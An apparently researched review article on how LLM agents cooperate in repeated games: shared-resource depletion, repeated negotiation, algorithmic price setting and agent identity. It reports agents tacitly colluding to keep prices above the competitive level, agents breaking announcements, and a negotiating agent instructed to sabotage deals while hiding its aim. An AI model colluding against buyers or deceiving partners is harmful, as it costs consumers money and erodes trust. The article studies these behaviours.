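| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Across all 11 models in the study, survival rates fell by 35% with a boss, 73% with a king and 87% with a king who could misreport. The number of rounds was the same throughout, so a future long enough for equals to cooperate was not long enough once one agent could take more. The boss results are the most surprising, because a boss moves last but can take no more than anyone else. Adding a boss was enough to make GPT-4o mini, which had always preserved the pool, fail to preserve it in every run.

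### Failing to foresee and failing to hold back

A group can ruin a shared resource because its members don't foresee how it will regrow, or because they do and take too much anyway. Piatti and colleagues favour the first explanation for GovSim. In separate test questions, models asked to choose a harvest on their own picked a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. Accuracy on these questions accounted for 92% of the variation in survival time between models. But the stronger models were better at almost everything, which weakens this result as evidence for the first explanation.

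Mixed groups in the reproduction provide more direct evidence. Curvo and colleagues had GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3 fish the same lake. In a published example, GPT-4o mini caught 20 tons in the first month, DeepSeek explained that the lake could not sustain this, and GPT-4o mini agreed to take 10 if the others did. An agent that cuts its catch once someone explains the problem probably hadn't understood it. With one GPT-4o mini among four DeepSeek agents, every run lasted the year. With two GPT-4o mini agents, only one run in three did, and with three or more, the lake never lasted beyond the first months. Stronger partners didn't always help, though. A group of four GPT-4 Turbo agents and one GPT-4o mini depleted the lake after about four months.

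Borah's results are hard to explain by a lack of foresight. In test questions about the pool, all six models calculated its regrowth almost perfectly. They also recognized 92% to 96% of the time that restraint would earn more over several rounds than taking the maximum at once. GPT-4o mini chose a sustainable amount in every test question, yet as king it took 96% of what the others had left, and its games ended after one round.

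Selfishness does not explain this either. If all four players take $15 a round, each earns 20 points per round and 240 over the game. A king who takes the remaining $75 in the first round earns 25 points and then nothing. These models could do that arithmetic, and a selfish king who used it would have held back. GPT-4o mini seems not to have acted on what it could work out about the pool, and test questions alone cannot reveal that failure.

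Even an agent that understands regrowth may take too much if it distrusts the others and sees no point in leaving fish for them to catch. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested this indirectly by having five copies of Qwen3.5-35B play GovSim without communication, under different reasoning instructions. Agents that predicted the others' harvests and chose the best reply survived for 32% of the 12 rounds on average, only slightly longer than agents with no such instruction (26%). Yuan and colleagues conclude that agents that expect the others to overharvest see this as a reason to harvest first.

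The paper's own method did far better, at 85%. It has each agent work out from the rules whether the group must divide a resource, and then take its share. This suggests that the model could calculate a sustainable share when the instructions directed it to. Giving one agent sole control of a lake would better distinguish between the explanations, since that agent would have nobody to distrust and would suffer all the effects of overfishing itself.

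### Longer games and a known end

Yuan and colleagues also ran GovSim for 120 rounds, ten times its usual length, with an end known in advance. In the fishery, groups using their method kept the lake full until the final rounds and then emptied it. Groups using two of the other methods lasted well in the 12-round fishery, but their fish stock collapsed long before the longer game ended.

The group does best by emptying the lake in the last round, because fish left after that are worth nothing. Backward induction predicts that selfish fishers will instead empty it in the first round. In the second-to-last round, a ton left in the lake doubles, but all five fishers then split the two tons, so the fisher who left it gets back only 0.4 tons and would do better to take the ton now. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Agents that deplete the lake only at the end are therefore behaving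 like a team with a shared plan.

The longer runs went less well in the other scenarios. Even with the new method, half of the pasture runs had ended by round 12 and half of the pollution runs by round 28. In almost every round the agents shared out the sustainable half of the stock, but then in a single round they shared out all of it. If the risk of this mistake were constant, it would be about 6% per round in the pasture and 2% in the pollution scenario, and only one pollution run in twenty would last 120 rounds. Players in a prisoner's dilemma can recover from a bad round, but an empty pasture doesn't regrow. A longer future makes restraint more valuable but also gives the agents more chances to make an irreversible mistake.

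The prompt in Borah's game stated how many rounds remained, which also seems to have affected play. Equal groups of Llama 3.3 70B averaged 920 points, with no variation between runs. A group earns exactly that by taking half the pool for 11 rounds and all of it in the twelfth. Taking half in the last round too would have earned 960, because players also earn points from what they leave. This pattern seems to match the last-round defection seen in two-player games. In the surviving runs that Borah shows for GPT-4o and o3, the king likewise took little until the last round and then took a large share.

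### How much weight the agents seem to give the future

None of these experiments varied δ. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) instead asked which value of δ would produce the behaviour they observed.

In the simulation, four copies of a model act as households that generate electricity by day and, at night, need more than they generate. They can draw the difference from a shared reserve, which regrows fastest when it is half full. They can also cut their own use or contribute to the reserve. Each agent is instructed to keep its own supply going for as long as the run lasts, but is not told that the run lasts 24 rounds. The agents cannot talk to one another or see one another's choices.

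The researchers changed only how fast the reserve regrew. When regrowth could cover the group's demand, all three models kept the reserve at or very near half full. When demand exceeded the maximum regrowth by 10% or 20%, all three overdrew it. At 20%, the reserve was effectively empty at some point in 29 of 30 runs. Over 90% of the resulting shortages came in the second half of the run, and they affected the same agents that had caused them.

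For comparison, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated how self-interested users would behave if they valued each round at δ times the one before. The table shows how far the reserve fell, on average, below the half-full level, as a fraction of that level.

| | Demand 10% too high | Demand 20% too high |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
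| Self-interested users, δ = 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Self-interested users, δ = 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

The models drained the reserve, and their results match those of users with a δ between about 0.90 and 0.92. Even purely selfish users would have preserved the reserve with a δ of 0.94 or higher. If δ is interpreted as the probability of another round, the models' results correspond to an expected 10 to 12 more rounds, whereas an expectation of about 17 would have been enough to save the reserve.

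The comparison does not show that the models discount the future at that rate. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues note that poor planning, a partial understanding of regrowth and a failure to coordinate could all produce the same behavior. The match also depends on a weight they chose, which counts a unit of shortage as twice as bad as a unit of reduced use. The agents never saw that weight. More reasoning effort cut Gemini's shortfall at the higher demand from 0.46 to 0.10, which suggests that Gemini's problem was planning, but it did not help GPT-5.4 mini or Grok 4.3.

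### Larger groups

When more users share a resource, each one's restraint matters less. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of 4 to 256 players in 20-round games. Three small models wrote strategies in words and then turned them into programs, which played in the models' place. Half the strategies came from prompts asking for a collective attitude and half from prompts asking for a selfish one.

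In the commons game used by Willis and colleagues, a player who defects takes twice as much as one who holds back. If everyone else holds back and the stock is full, one defector in a group of four lowers the next round's stock by 16%. In a group of 64, one defector lowers it by less than 1% but still doubles its own harvest. Each program also sees only how many players held back in the previous round, so it cannot retaliate against a particular defector. They note that strategies like tit-for-tat are harder to apply with so many players.

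They then simulated 512 users who could copy the model and attitude of more successful users. The table shows the group's total payoff after 2,000 generations, on a scale from the worst possible result (0%) to the best (100%).

| | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Common-pool resource | 91% | 15% |
| Public goods game | 65% | 4% |
| Collective-risk dilemma | 57% | 23% |

When groups are small, some consist entirely of collective strategies by chance, and these groups do so well that other users copy their strategies. With groups of 64, this almost never happens, and selfish strategies took over in all three games. The exact figures depend on how strongly success drives imitation, but the risk was greater in larger groups at every setting tested.

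Yuan and colleagues found a similar effect when the models themselves chose each harvest. They raised the number of agents from 5 to 100 while the pool stayed at 100 units. By 50 agents, the groups using other methods had almost all collapsed early, partly because some agents miscalculated and kept asking for half the pool, which is the right amount for a single user. At 100 agents, calculating correctly isn't enough, because the sustainable share is half a unit and agents can take only whole units. Half of them must take one unit and half must take nothing, but they have no way to agree on who gets nothing.

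The collective-risk dilemma is a related problem with no shared stock to deplete. A group avoids a disaster only if enough members contribute. In the version that Willis and colleagues used, each contributor gives up 1 point per round, and everyone receives 2 points if at least half contribute. Contributing therefore leaves a member better off only when the group would otherwise be one contributor short, which is rarer in a large group. The group's total is highest when exactly half contribute, but the collective strategies often contributed more than that. Because of these extra contributions, free riders harmed nobody at first. Users then copied the free riders until too few contributors remained.

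## Repeated negotiation and price setting

Negotiators must first agree on a deal, whereas fishers who share a lake only have to limit their catch. Each negotiator may refuse a deal that would benefit both sides, hoping for a better one. Cooperation in a negotiation means reaching efficient agreements and then keeping them. An agreement is efficient if no other deal would make one party better off without making another worse off.

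When the same parties expect to negotiate again, one that concedes today can ask the other to do the same next time. Each can also check whether the other kept its earlier promises. But Shi and colleagues recorded agents breaking their announcements, which shows that agents may go on lying even when others can see it.

Rejecting a low offer can also pay off in later rounds. Suppose that in each of five rounds, one player proposes how to split a dollar and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything that round. A responder who accepts 20 cents every round earns a dollar in total. If a single rejection would raise all later offers to 40 cents, rejecting only the first offer earns $1.60. In the last round, a rejection only loses money. In a published log from *Simulating Human Strategic Behavior* (2024), an agent in the responder's role similarly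 planned to hold out for 40 cents, but to consider accepting 30 if no good offer had come by the final round.

### Later rounds and later deals

Most bargaining experiments have several rounds of offers, but all the rounds concern one deal. Patience within a single deal mainly affects who gets the larger share. In a model that the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, two players take turns proposing a split, and each values a deal one round later at δ times the same deal now. A proposer should offer just enough to make waiting pointless for the other. If x is Player 1's share when proposing and y is Player 2's share when proposing, then

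1 − x = δ₂y and 1 − y = δ₁x, so x = (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂).

If both players have a δ of 0.9 and Player 1 proposes first, Player 1 gets 53%. If Player 2's δ drops to 0.5, Player 1 gets 91%. They agree immediately in both cases, so patience changes the split but not whether they cooperate.

Neither side has a reason to settle early if delay doesn't reduce its payoff. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) gave agents up to ten rounds to agree on a supply contract. The agents took longer when the prompt and the payoffs no longer included a discount factor of 0.9. They therefore seem to respond to losses from delay within a deal, but this doesn't show whether they would give up something now for the sake of a later deal.

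Few experiments with language models could show whether the prospect of future dealings changes how agents negotiate. The agents in *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) remembered nothing from one negotiation to the next, and *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) also tested separate bargaining sessions. *M3-BENCH* includes a lending game in which a borrower can repay or default in each of eight episodes, but the number of episodes is fixed.

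*Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) comes closer. In its trust game, models played once, six times with the same partner, or up to six times with a die roll after each round that could end the game. But the die only shortens the game, from six rounds to about four on average, and the players still know the maximum. The design therefore can't separate the effect of an open-ended future from that of a fixed one, whereas Dal Bó's experiment with students could. Hardly any bargaining study varies how many future deals the same agents can expect.

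### Twenty negotiations with a hidden blocker

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed experiment on repeated negotiation, which examines how agents use their past experience of one another. Five agents negotiated 20 projects in a row. Each project had five issues, such as budget and location, with four options per issue. The agents took turns proposing a complete package, which passed if at least four of the five accepted it, counting the proposer. If no package passed within 15 rounds, the negotiation failed.

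One agent's goal was for every negotiation to fail, and it had to hide this behind plausible objections. The other four were honest, but one or two of them were "hard bargainers", told to hold out for more than their minimum. Every project had at least seven packages that met all four honest agents' minimums.

After each negotiation, the agents gave one another private trust scores between 0 and 1, and only these scores carried over to the next project. Sarker and colleagues compared three ways of producing them: a formula applied to counts of good and bad behaviour, a fixed list of five measures, and the model's own criteria. Some agents received only the scores, while others also received advice on how to use them when proposing and voting. The table averages results across the three scoring methods.

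| Negotiations that ended in a deal | Gemini 2.5 Flash, two hard bargainers | Gemini 2.5 Flash, one | Grok 4.1 Fast, two | Grok 4.1 Fast, one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trust scores | 47.0% | 36.5% | 41.5% | 45.5% |
| Trust scores only | 49.5% | 45.5% | 44.3% | 39.2% |
| Trust scores and advice | 47.5% | 47.0% | 52.0% | 65.0% |
| Random scores and advice | 46.5% | 33.5% | 46.5% | 55.5% |

The agents were good at finding the blocker. With two hard bargainers, the agents gave the blocker the lowest score in at least 82% of their assessments by the fifth negotiation. But without advice, no scoring method produced a statistically clear rise in agreements.

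The voting rule helps explain why, because a package can pass with one rejection but not two. The blocker's rejection is the first, so every honest agent in effect has a veto. In the setting with two hard bargainers, about 90% of Gemini's failed negotiations with trust scores included a package that met every honest agent's minimum and failed because one hard bargainer rejected it along with the blocker. For Grok, the figure was up to 48%. The hard bargainer usually knew who the blocker was, but recognized in only 0.8% of cases that this made its own vote decisive.

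Advice helped Grok agents by changing how they voted. When Sarker and colleagues gave advised Grok agents the trust scores that unadvised agents had formed, agreement rose by 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points in the setting with one hard bargainer. Since the scores were the same, their accuracy does not explain the increase. Advice made no clear difference to Gemini agents, which ignored or overrode their trust scores in most of their deciding rejections.

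Delay also carried no penalty until the fifteenth round. Successful negotiations took about 9 to 13 rounds on average, and one agent rejected an offer in round eight because it was "way too early to settle". Having many rounds left can therefore encourage agents to hold out.

Sarker and colleagues always ran 20 negotiations, so their results do not show how the prospect of further negotiations affects agreement. The design also gave agents little reason to build a reputation, because agents could not see the scores that others had given them. In effect, the experiment tested whether agents can use a record of the past, and it showed that they can form an accurate record without letting it affect their votes.

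### Why patient sellers can keep prices high

Pricing experiments test more directly how the prospect of future interaction affects cooperation, but here cooperation between sellers harms buyers. Competing sellers engage in tacit collusion when they keep prices high without an explicit agreement.

The main experiments with language models use the same simulated market, so it makes a good example. Two sellers offer similar products that cost $1 each to supply. Each round, both set a price without knowing the other's, and buyers respond to the two prices. The competitive price is about $1.47. At that price, neither seller can earn more in the current round by changing its own price alone. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about $1.92. The market's demand formula gives these profits per round, for 100 potential buyers:

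| Seller's price | Rival's price | Seller's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.47 | $1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| $1.92 | $1.92 | 33.8 | 33.8 |
| $1.66 | $1.92 | 41.2 | 20.1 |

The last row shows the most profitable way to undercut a rival who charges the monopoly price. The four profits have the same order as the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma, with T = 41.2, R = 33.8, P = 22.3 and S = 20.1. If undercutting leads both sellers to charge the competitive price for ever, the cooperation threshold is

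δ* = (41.2 − 33.8)/(41.2 − 22.3) ≈ 0.39.

At δ = 0.95, keeping the monopoly price is worth about 675 and undercutting about 465. At δ = 0, only the current round counts, so undercutting is worth more (41.2 versus 33.8). Sellers need less patience to sustain a lower shared price. At $1.80, the threshold for δ is only about 0.26, and the sellers still get 90% of the extra profit that a monopolist could make.

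### Prices above the competitive level

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put pairs of GPT-4 agents in this market for 300 rounds. The prompt made long-run profit the top priority. It did not give the demand formula, suggest collusion or reveal that the rival was also a program. Each agent saw up to 100 past rounds of prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

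Fish and colleagues tested two versions of the prompt, with 21 runs each. The first repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability. The second encouraged riskier experiments and mentioned that a seller usually sells more by charging less than its competitor. Both led to prices above the competitive level. With the second version, prices averaged $1.69 over the last 50 rounds, about 15% above that level. The first led to clearly higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly level, and to profits close to a monopolist's.

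The wording seems to have changed what the agents paid attention to. The information about undercutting did not cause the difference, because agents with the first prompt also knew, when asked, that a lower price sells more. A firm could therefore raise prices with a harmless-sounding instruction, without intending to collude. The result also held for a model newer than GPT-4. In February 2026, pairs of GPT-5.2 agents with the first prompt charged $1.79 on average.

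Fish and colleagues then looked for signs that the agents kept prices high to avoid a price war. Of 88,419 sentences from the agents' plans, 239 mentioned a price war, nearly all as something to avoid. To test whether such sentences affected prices, they returned to earlier points in the runs, erased an agent's notes and replaced its plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent's next price rose by about 4 cents on average. Replacing the plan with a sentence about undercutting lowered the price by about 4 cents. Since the notes were erased in both tests, the opposite effects must come from the content of the sentences.

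The agents seem to have overestimated the danger of cutting prices. When a rival had charged 10 cents less in the previous round, an agent with the first prompt charged only about 1 cent less. Because prices also tend to persist, a lasting 10-cent cut by one seller would eventually lower the other's price by about 2 cents. At that rate, a seller that permanently dropped from $1.92 to $1.66 would still earn about 39 per round, more than the 33.8 from colluding. A large, sudden cut might provoke a stronger reaction than this average one, and forcing one agent to make such a cut would test this.

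Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, likewise found no evidence of credible threats between the pairs of pretrained pricing programs they examined. High prices may therefore last because neither seller tries undercutting for long enough to learn that it is profitable. If so, the theory of repeated games correctly predicts the high prices, but the threat it uses to explain them may be mostly absent.

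### Changing how much sellers value the future

Agents might charge high prices because they value later profits, or only because they never discovered the benefits of undercutting. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether later profits mattered to the agents by changing the discount factor in the prompt. They used a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model in the same market, with ten runs per condition. A run ended once the sellers' prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds.

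| Pair of sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient (δ = 0.95) | $1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted (δ = 0) | $1.62 | 10% |
| Both patient, but only one sees the rival's past prices | $1.58 | 7% |
| Both short-sighted | $1.47 | about 0% |

This is among the more direct tests of how much weight models give the future. The patient and short-sighted pairs used the same model and faced the same market. Both played many rounds, saw their history and had to write a plan for later rounds, so the mention of a future cannot explain the difference in their prices. The two values of δ fall on either side of the threshold of 0.39, unlike those in several of the prisoner's dilemma studies. The short-sighted pairs found the competitive price, so an inability to find it cannot explain the patient pairs' higher prices.

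The test is still limited because, like the donation games of Zhu and colleagues, it varied a discount factor, not the chance of another round. It also used only the extremes of 0 and 0.95, so it can't show whether behaviour changes near the threshold. An agent that reads δ = 0 as "compete" and δ = 0.95 as "avoid price wars" would produce the same results without any calculation.

A check with GPT-5 mini supports this simpler reading. Its patient pairs charged $2.31, which is 57% above the competitive price and well above the monopoly price. According to the demand formula, sellers at that price earn about 24 per round, barely more than the 22.3 they would earn by competing. Its short-sighted pairs charged $1.05, which leaves about a tenth of the competitive profit. The model responded to δ in the right direction, but it overshot so far both ways that it cannot have been maximizing what the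 prompt asked for. Instructing the patient pairs to avoid collusion lowered their prices to about $1.04.

Fish and colleagues gave agents the vaguer instruction that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later. Prices barely changed, averaging $1.685 with the statement and $1.689 without it. However, the agents became more likely to write about price wars, perhaps because the statement drew attention to the future. The price result is consistent with the effect of δ found by Keppo and colleagues, because a seller with a δ of 0.95 also prefers earlier profit, and theory predicts a change only if the seller's patience falls below the threshold.

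### Unequal sellers

Pairing a patient seller with a short-sighted one cut prices from 22% to 10% above the competitive level of $1.47. In theory, collusion should fail completely, because a seller that ignores the future has no reason to resist undercutting. But prices can stay above the competitive level without any collusion. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the patient seller charged about $1.65. The most profitable reply in a single round is about $1.55, since a rival's high price leaves room to charge more. A patient seller that expects this kind of reply does best to charge about $1.64. These two prices would average 8% above the competitive level, so most of the measured 10% may come from the patient seller anticipating its rival's reply and the rival maximizing its immediate profit.

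Unequal data worked differently, because both sellers were patient. Keppo and colleagues extend the formula for the threshold to a seller whose rival notices undercutting only with probability ρ:

δ* = (T − R)/(T − R + ρ(R − P)).

With the profits above, the threshold rises from 0.39 when detection is certain to 0.56 when ρ is one half. This rise fits the direction of the result but doesn't explain its size, because even with a 5% chance of detection the threshold is 0.93, still below the sellers' 0.95. A seller that can't see its rival's prices can also get a clue from its own sales, which would fall from about 36 units to 22 if the rival undercut the monopoly price.

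The agents' behaviour suggests a simpler cause. In the published example, the seller without price data settled at $1.60 and did not react when the other tried a higher price. The other seller then undercut it at $1.55. Even patient sellers can hardly raise prices together if one cannot see that the other has raised its price.

### More sellers and other algorithms

Keppo and colleagues also ran markets with three, four and five patient sellers, and concluded that collusion becomes more fragile as the number of sellers grows. Their published percentages compare every market with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, but the same demand formula gives lower competitive prices for larger markets.

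| Sellers | Average price | Published rise | Competitive price for that many sellers | Rise above it | Rounds until prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | 22% | $1.47 | 22% | 195 |
| 3 | $2.00 | 36% | $1.37 | 46% | 208 |
| 4 | $1.63 | 11% | $1.33 | 23% | 542 |
| 5 | $1.51 | 3% | $1.31 | 15% | never |

Three sellers charged $2.00, exactly what a monopolist with all three products would charge, although agents might also easily converge on $2.00 because it is a round number. With five sellers, prices never settled. The lowest of the five prices in the last round was $1.51, so the average was probably higher. Adding sellers made collusion slower and weaker, but buyers in the five-seller market still paid at least 15% more than the competitive price.

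Larger groups did worse. They have more trouble settling on a common price, and the agents' written explanations became more defensive as the number of sellers grew. Insufficient patience can't explain the result, because even with five sellers, the patience threshold for keeping the monopoly price is only about 0.62.

Differences in the type of pricing program affected prices more than differences in ability. When Keppo and colleagues paired the 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter version, prices still rose 21% above the competitive level, although they took more than twice as long to settle. The larger model kept its price steady and the smaller one gradually followed. When the language model was paired with a Q-learning program, which learns from trial and error how much each price tends to earn, prices did not settle within 1,000 rounds. The lower of the two final prices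 averaged 2% above the competitive level if the Q-learning program had stopped learning and 8% if it was still learning. The language model repeatedly held its price steady to encourage cooperation, but the Q-learning program kept changing its own.

Q-learning programs can collude, but in earlier work they needed around 1.5 million rounds of practice first. Luo and colleagues found that trained Q-learning programs colluded less when they had fewer rounds together. Language model agents depended more on their past play, and those that had colluded more tended to return to high prices even after a rival had exploited them.

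## What the findings mean for systems of many agents

The pricing agents met the same rival for hundreds of rounds and could usually look up what it had charged. In most of the other experiments, the agents learned from the prompt that there would be further rounds and what their partner had done, and often the value of δ. An agent that books freight or buys data for a customer may have no repeat partner and none of this information.

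For a shadow of the future to exist, an agent must meet the same partner again, the partner must recognize it, somebody must remember what happened, and the consequences must reach whoever makes the decision. Established firms usually meet these conditions, but software agents can fail any of them because they may start each session with no memory of earlier ones, run as many copies, switch to a new model version or take a new name.

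| Condition | Fresh session | Many copies | New model version | New name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same partner again | Possible | Perhaps a different copy | Same account, perhaps different behaviour | Looks like a first meeting |
| Recognition | Works if the account name lasts | Copies look alike | Name hides the change | Fails |
| Memory | Fails unless the operator stores a record | Fails unless copies share a record | Survives outside the model | Old record no longer applies |
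| Consequences reach the decision-maker | Session has already ended | Another copy bears them | The successor bears them | The abandoned name bears them |

Memory is the easiest problem to fix, since an operator can store a record and put it in the next prompt. Making an agent bear the consequences of its actions is harder. If an agent cheats a supplier in the morning and the supplier refuses to deal in the afternoon, the user loses money, but the morning session is unaffected. The agent will weigh that loss only if it has been instructed or trained to. For some models, describing future interactions in the prompt may be enough. In the donation games of Zhu and colleagues, several models changed their play when only the discount factor in the prompt changed.

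### When a new name costs nothing

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied what happens when players can't recognize each other because anyone can sign up again under another name. In their model, a large population meets in random pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma with T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1. Everyone can look up the full record of every name. After each round, a fraction α of the players leaves and as many newcomers arrive, so each player's chance of another round is δ = 1 − α.

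If names are permanent, players can cooperate with everyone except those who broke this rule in the previous round. If nobody makes mistakes, this rule can sustain cooperation whenever δ is at least 0.5, the same threshold as for a fixed pair with these payoffs. But if players can change their names at will, a player can defect, collect 2 points and come back as a newcomer whom everybody trusts.

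The remedy is to make newcomers pay dues. When an established player meets a newcomer, the newcomer cooperates and the established player defects with probability q. Cheating on another established player gains 1 point now. Returning as a newcomer then costs q(2 − α) points on average, and the cheat is still around to pay with probability 1 − α. In a large population with few mistakes, honesty therefore pays when

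(1 − α)(2 − α)q ≥ 1.

For players who expect ten rounds (α = 0.1), q must be about 0.58. For players who expect fewer than about 2.6 rounds, even exploiting every newcomer is not enough, so dues cannot stop agents that exist for only one or two jobs from defecting.

Dues are also wasteful, because the newcomer loses 2 points and the established player gains only 1. The loss is α/(2 − α) of what full cooperation would earn, or about 5% for players who expect ten rounds and 14% for those who expect four. Friedman and Resnick proved that no equilibrium does noticeably better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes.

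Language models might not withhold cooperation from newcomers. In the reputation games run by Tewolde and colleagues, models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. If models did the same in a real market, an agent could get more cooperation by taking a new name than by keeping one with a good record. But in those games, partners lacked a record only in the first round, when everyone was new, so the result may just show how models open a game.

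A fee for each new name could replace the dues, but Friedman and Resnick point out that no single fee suits everyone. Suppose money matters 100 times less to rich players than to poor ones. With ten expected rounds, the fee must be about 111 to deter the rich from cheating, which is far more than the 10 that a lifetime of cooperation is worth to a poor player. Friedman and Resnick prefer a name that each person can obtain only once per marketplace. An intermediary checks who is asking and certifies the name without seeing it, using a cryptographic technique called a blind signature.

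### Identifiers for agents

That solution depends on counting people, and agents are harder to count. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) notes that methods for proving an account belongs to a unique human do not work for agents, which an operator can duplicate at almost no cost. It suggests using model fingerprints, statements from the operator or a deposit instead.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes identifying an agent partly by fingerprints of its algorithm and behaviour. These could expose an operator who secretly swaps the model behind a trusted name. But an honest upgrade may also change the fingerprints, and then partners must decide whether the agent's old record still applies.

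*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead proposes tying each agent to a verified principal, the person or organization it acts for, and letting others see when several agents share a principal. This guards against Sybil attacks, in which one party creates many identities that vouch for each other. It also comes closest to meeting the condition about consequences, because the principal can still lose business after the session ends. *AgentValve* (2026) limits payments so that adding fake identities to a group cannot increase the amount that honest agents risk on it.

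Even a lasting identity may not keep an agent honest. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models reputation as capital, with a better and longer record attracting more business. The agent then has more to lose by cheating, but the extra business also gives it more to steal. Cheating is profitable when the immediate gain exceeds the cost of starting again plus the future income that the old reputation would have brought. A deposit that the agent forfeits for cheating strengthens the incentive to be honest, but it also makes honest work more expensive.

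Practice is far from these proposals, as a large public registry shows. ERC-8004 is a standard for registering and rating agents on Ethereum and similar blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single company runs. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected ERC-8004 records on three blockchains from the launch in early 2026 to 13 May.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
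|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid registration and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Median cost of posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated Sybil accounts | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no valid ratings without those reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The registry bars owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can open another account and rate them from there. Reviewers do not need to have dealt with the agent, so the number of ratings does not measure repeat business. A single extreme rating can also distort an average. The most-rated agent averaged 99.9 over 1,552 ratings, and one more rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero.

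Owners can also transfer these identities, so a buyer can acquire a good record without earning it. But Friedman and Resnick cite a model by the economist Steven Tadelis in which the chance to sell a name gives its owner a reason to behave well until the end.

### Whose future counts

The session in which a model makes a decision soon ends, but the user has to live with any mistakes. The company that made the model also outlasts the session, and its model may be advising both sides of the same deal. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) treats that company as the long-run player. In the paper's theory, several providers each advise a share of a large population whose members meet at random to play a game. Each provider wants the highest total payoff for its own clients.

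Such a provider may favour cooperation even in a single round, where there is no shadow of the future. In one of their examples, a provider that advises 90% of the players in a prisoner's dilemma tells its clients to cooperate, because they mostly meet each other. A rival that advises the other 10% exploits this by telling its clients to defect. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the large provider's clients would average 2.7 points and the small one's 4.6.

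Repetition gives the large provider a way to respond. Shaki and colleagues prove a folk theorem showing that providers who are patient enough can come as close as they like to any feasible set of payoffs that gives each provider more than the others could limit it to. No provider could gain more than a tiny amount by departing from the plan that produces these payoffs.

The main difficulty in the proof is identifying which provider cheated. Providers can see how often players take each action, but not who advised whom. If slightly too many players defect, any provider might be responsible.

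In the proof, providers therefore take turns being under review. The provider under review mostly follows the plan, but at secret, random moments it tells all its clients to make a conspicuous move. If another provider is cheating, it will eventually do so during one of these tests. The combined departure from the plan will then be larger than the reviewed provider could have caused alone, so that provider is cleared and the next one comes under review. If departures are too frequent but never that large, the other providers punish the one under review for a set period.

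The theorem assumes that clients always follow the advice they get, that everyone knows how clients are divided among providers, and that the game stays the same. It also assumes that providers care only about their clients' payoffs and value later rounds almost as much as the present one. Shaki and colleagues describe how systems might develop, not how they work now. In the experiments covered so far, models pursued whatever goal the prompt gave them, if any. A company's future could affect its model's choices only through training, for instance if the company rewarded the model for how well all its clients did together.

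Like other folk theorems, this one allows harmful outcomes as well as good ones. Providers could use the same threats to keep their clients' prices high, since the theory does not count losses to buyers outside the game.

### Cooperation without meeting again

A designer whose agents rarely meet the same partner twice can change the rules of the game. Tewolde and colleagues compared repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts. The table gives average payoffs on their scale from 0 (all agents defect) to 1 (all agents cooperate).

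| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off game | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Same partner repeatedly | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Changing partners, simple record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Changing partners, extended record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
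| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

In the reputation games, the simple record showed the current partner's last three rounds. The extended record also showed how that partner's earlier partners had previously behaved. This addition lowered the average payoff in all four games, even though in theory it helps by distinguishing a player who exploited somebody from one who punished a cheat. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, the extended record did better than the simple one when the window was two rounds or δ was 0.9. Both versions require lasting names and a record that nobody can fake, which ERC-8004 does not yet provide.

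A mediator moves for any player who delegates to it. It announces in advance what it will do for each possible number of delegating players. A good plan for the prisoner's dilemma is to cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a player whose partner delegates earns 2 by delegating too and at most 1 by acting alone. The players proposed and voted on the plans themselves. The players don't need to meet again, but the mediator must control the delegated moves and be unable to depart from its plan.

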